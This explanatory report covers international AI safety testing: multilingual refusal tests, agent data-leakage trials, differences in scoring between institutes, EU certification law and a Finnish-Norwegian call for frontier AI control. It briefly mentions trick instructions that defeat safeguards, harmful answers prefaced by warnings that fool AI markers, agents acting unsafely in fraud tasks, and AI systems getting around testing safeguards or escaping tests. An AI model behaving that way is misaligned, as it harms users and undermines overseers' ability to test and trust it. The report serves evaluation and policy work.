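The model scored 73.3% in Britain, 77.5% in Singapore and 82.7% in the United States on a reading test that included questions the text didn't answer. This time the scores differed because the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving their instructions, not because anyone had made a mistake. The American test therefore came closer to measuring the best the model could do.

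The second exercise tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in Telugu or Kiswahili as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards in other languages were usually a little weaker. On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were weakest against trick instructions. In Japan's runs, these worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. A British buyer could rely on Japan's English result, but a Japanese buyer who did so would badly underestimate the risk.

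Even when a prompt is translated correctly, what counts as a good answer can differ between countries. One prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, and Canada's testers pointed out that its copyright had expired in their country in 2016. In Britain it lasts until the end of 2035, so a model that prints the whole poem may infringe copyright there but not in Canada.

Testers often use another AI model to mark the answers because human markers are slow and expensive. In the second exercise, the marking model's results differed from those of human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers. Many of the disputed answers, in all languages, opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the marking model passed them because of the warning.

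AI markers disagreed with people more often when they marked agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), one AI marker disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. On average, one agent behaved safely in only about 46% of the fraud and leak tasks, and the other in about 23%.

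In the hacking part of that exercise, testers deliberately varied settings such as *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on a set of 79 tasks by about 39% but had no clear effect on the other model. Two institutes using different temperatures could therefore get different results for the first model even if they agreed on the second.

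Seah and colleagues also found faults in the test. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that the test computer couldn't reach, so both models failed it every time. Signs of faults in the test environment appeared in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The faults didn't cause all of these failures, but they made the comparison between the models less fair than it looked from the scores.

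### Two institutes and three agents

The most direct check on whether one country's test results hold in another is from June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singaporean and Korean institutes agreed on 12 tasks, such as handling a refund or booking a flight, and each wrote six. Both tested the same agents with the same marking criteria and AI marker, but each built its own test software. An agent passed a run only if it did everything correctly and leaked nothing.

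| Agent | Singapore's tasks, run in Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run in Korea | Korea's tasks, run in Singapore | Korea's tasks, run in Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Model C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs of scores differ by less than five percentage points. The sixth differs by 23 points, with Model B passing 35 of 60 runs of Singapore's tasks in Singapore and 21 of 60 in Korea. Chance would produce a gap that large in only about one in 100 comparisons, but it is more likely to produce at least one among six.

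The detailed results are more encouraging. Model B kept the data safe in all 60 Singaporean runs and in 59 of the 60 Korean ones, so the gap came from how often it completed the task correctly. Both institutes also ranked the three agents in the same order on the combined measure for each set of tasks. An official could have used either institute's report to find out which agent was most careful with data, but would have found quite different figures for how often Model B would do a job properly.

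### Points of agreement

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. The members agreed that testers should decide what they want to learn before they begin, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, check their results for errors, and state how uncertain they are. Testers should also match the test to its purpose, which may be to find a model's best or ordinary performance. They should describe each test separately, put the main findings in plain language, and consider other languages and cultures.

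Few testers would object to any of this, though the joint exercises show how easily they can fall short of it. The members also listed five questions they couldn't yet agree on. By July, individual institutes had published answers to three: what to share, what to test first when money is short, and how to test whole systems instead of models. The two still open are whether every test needs a theory of how the measured skill could lead to harm, and how far testers may depart from a standard report form.

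The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published their first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. It covers automated tests, mostly of what models can do, and assumes that testers use existing tests. It leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Many of the results that worry governments most come from these kinds of tests. The AI Security Institute says the members plan to cover agents next.

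The guidance says testers should always mark different models' answers in the same way, but may give each model different instructions if they want to know the best it can do. That would justify the American approach to the reading test, provided the report said so.

Another recommendation is to keep the questions used for improving a test separate from those used for the final score. For example, a model might have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, however the tester words the instructions. If the tester tries 20 wordings on the same 100 questions and reports the best score, that score will average about 78% by luck alone. The winning wording would score only about 70% on new questions. If an institute abroad had scored a rival model on separate questions and found 75%, buyers comparing the two results would choose the weaker model.

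The guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. With only 100 questions, that leaves 20 to 30, and a score of 70% on 25 questions has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Holding questions back avoids a flattering score, but with so few the result is very imprecise. With 1,000 questions and 250 held back, the margin shrinks to about six points. The members call their percentages a rule of thumb because the number of questions matters more than the share.

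### Trusting a result without repeating the test

Good methods help only if other governments can see that a tester used them. The three institutes in the first exercise found the error in the maths scores because they shared their code and logs with each other. If Singapore had published only its score of 89.9%, others might have concluded that the model was worse at maths than it was.

Governments that trust each other can divide the testing. When the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they ran "separate but complementary tests", according to CAISI. This saved time, but each institute had to rely on the other for whatever it hadn't covered itself.

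An institute can check a partner's work without repeating all of it. If the partner reports that a model solved 80% of 500 tasks, the institute can rerun 50 chosen at random and should find that the model solves about 40. The number will rarely fall below 34 by chance, so a result of 30 would be a reason to ask for the logs. The check requires access to the same version of the model, which the developer may not grant.

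Secrecy makes it harder for one country to trust another's tests. The American centre joined the agreement that tests should be transparent and repeatable, but has since reportedly had to stop publishing its reports on leading models. Close allies may still see these reports in private, but Kenya, also a member of the Network, might not, and countries outside the Network have even less reason to expect them.

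### Certificates and the law

Even with good results from all ten members, a company would still have to complete the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires before selling a face recognition system in the EU. It could include the results in its technical documentation, and a notified body could take them into account, but the body would have to reach its own conclusion and take responsibility for the certificate.

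Inside the EU, recognition is automatic. If a German notified body certifies an AI system, the company can sell it in Portugal without another assessment. Portuguese authorities don't have to know the German testers, because the same law binds every notified body. The risk is that if one careless assessor certifies a faulty system, it can be sold in every member state.

Article 39 of the AI Act lets assessors from outside the EU work in this system if the EU has an agreement with their country and they either meet the same requirements as European assessors or ensure equivalent compliance. A recital asks the Commission to pursue such agreements. The EU already has some with countries including the United States, Japan and Australia, but they predate the AI Act and cover particular kinds of product.

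Under a mutual recognition agreement, a country usually accepts the other country's assessors but not its rules. A laboratory in Japan would check a system against EU law, so a Japanese manufacturer wouldn't need an assessor in Europe. A certificate of compliance with Japanese law would still have no effect in the EU.

Such agreements also depend on politics. British testing companies lost their status as notified bodies when the UK left the single market at the end of 2020, although their staff and laboratories had not changed. In May 2021 the EU declined to update the medical device chapter of its agreement with Switzerland during a dispute over their wider relationship, and Swiss manufacturers suddenly faced new obstacles. A company that relied on a foreign assessor for its AI system would run the same risk.

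A regulator can also lose trust in another's work while their agreement remains in force. Europe and the United States largely rely on each other's certification of aircraft. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the European regulator carried out its own review and test flights before letting the aircraft return to service.

General-purpose models need no certificate, so Article 39 doesn't affect their developers. For these models, foreign results can have a more direct influence. If Britain's institute reports that a model attacks outsiders, the AI Office can treat the report as a reason to investigate. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, requires their tests to be valid and reproducible. The Network's work on methods can help the AI Office judge whether they are.

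### The Finnish and Norwegian proposal

The Network can't require developers to submit models or its own members to act on findings. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called for something stronger. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards. At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, including those of Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). A day later, 21 countries and the European Commission were on the list (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

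The signatories want mandatory safety tests for the most advanced models, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

Small countries have the most to gain from an international testing body. Iceland has about 400,000 people and can't build hacking tests like Britain's, but its hospitals face the same attackers. An international body could test a model once and send the results to every member. It could also warn all of them when a model escapes from a test, so that governments don't have to learn of it from the press. And it might include countries outside the present Network, whose ten members don't represent most of the world's population.

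Uuk, summarizing Politico's coverage, reports that the United States opposes international regulation because it fears harm to innovation, and that President Trump has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence as a "hoax". Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission answered that good regulation creates the trust that innovation depends on. She promised to keep seeking an agreement, said that talks were under way in forums such as the G7, and called for national institutes to cooperate more closely.

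The American objection is strongest against a body whose members must all agree before a model can go on sale, because any one of twenty governments could then delay a release for its own reasons. The objection is weaker against shared testing, which could spare developers from answering the same questions in several countries. But shared testing would need American cooperation to work well, because many of the leading developers are American and their government has already asked them once to withhold new models from an ally. Without that cooperation, the signatories could still make testing a condition for selling in their own markets. The EU already has part of that power through the AI Office.

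The other difficulty is technical. If a treaty had set a pass mark of 80% on the reading test from the Network's first exercise, the same model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore. A single international laboratory would avoid this contradiction, but it would still have to choose between the three ways of asking the questions, and developers would have a lot of money at stake in the choice.

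On 9 November 2026, in Paris, some governments and companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). A company that breaks this pledge by withholding a warning violates the law only where a statute such as the AI Act already requires a report.
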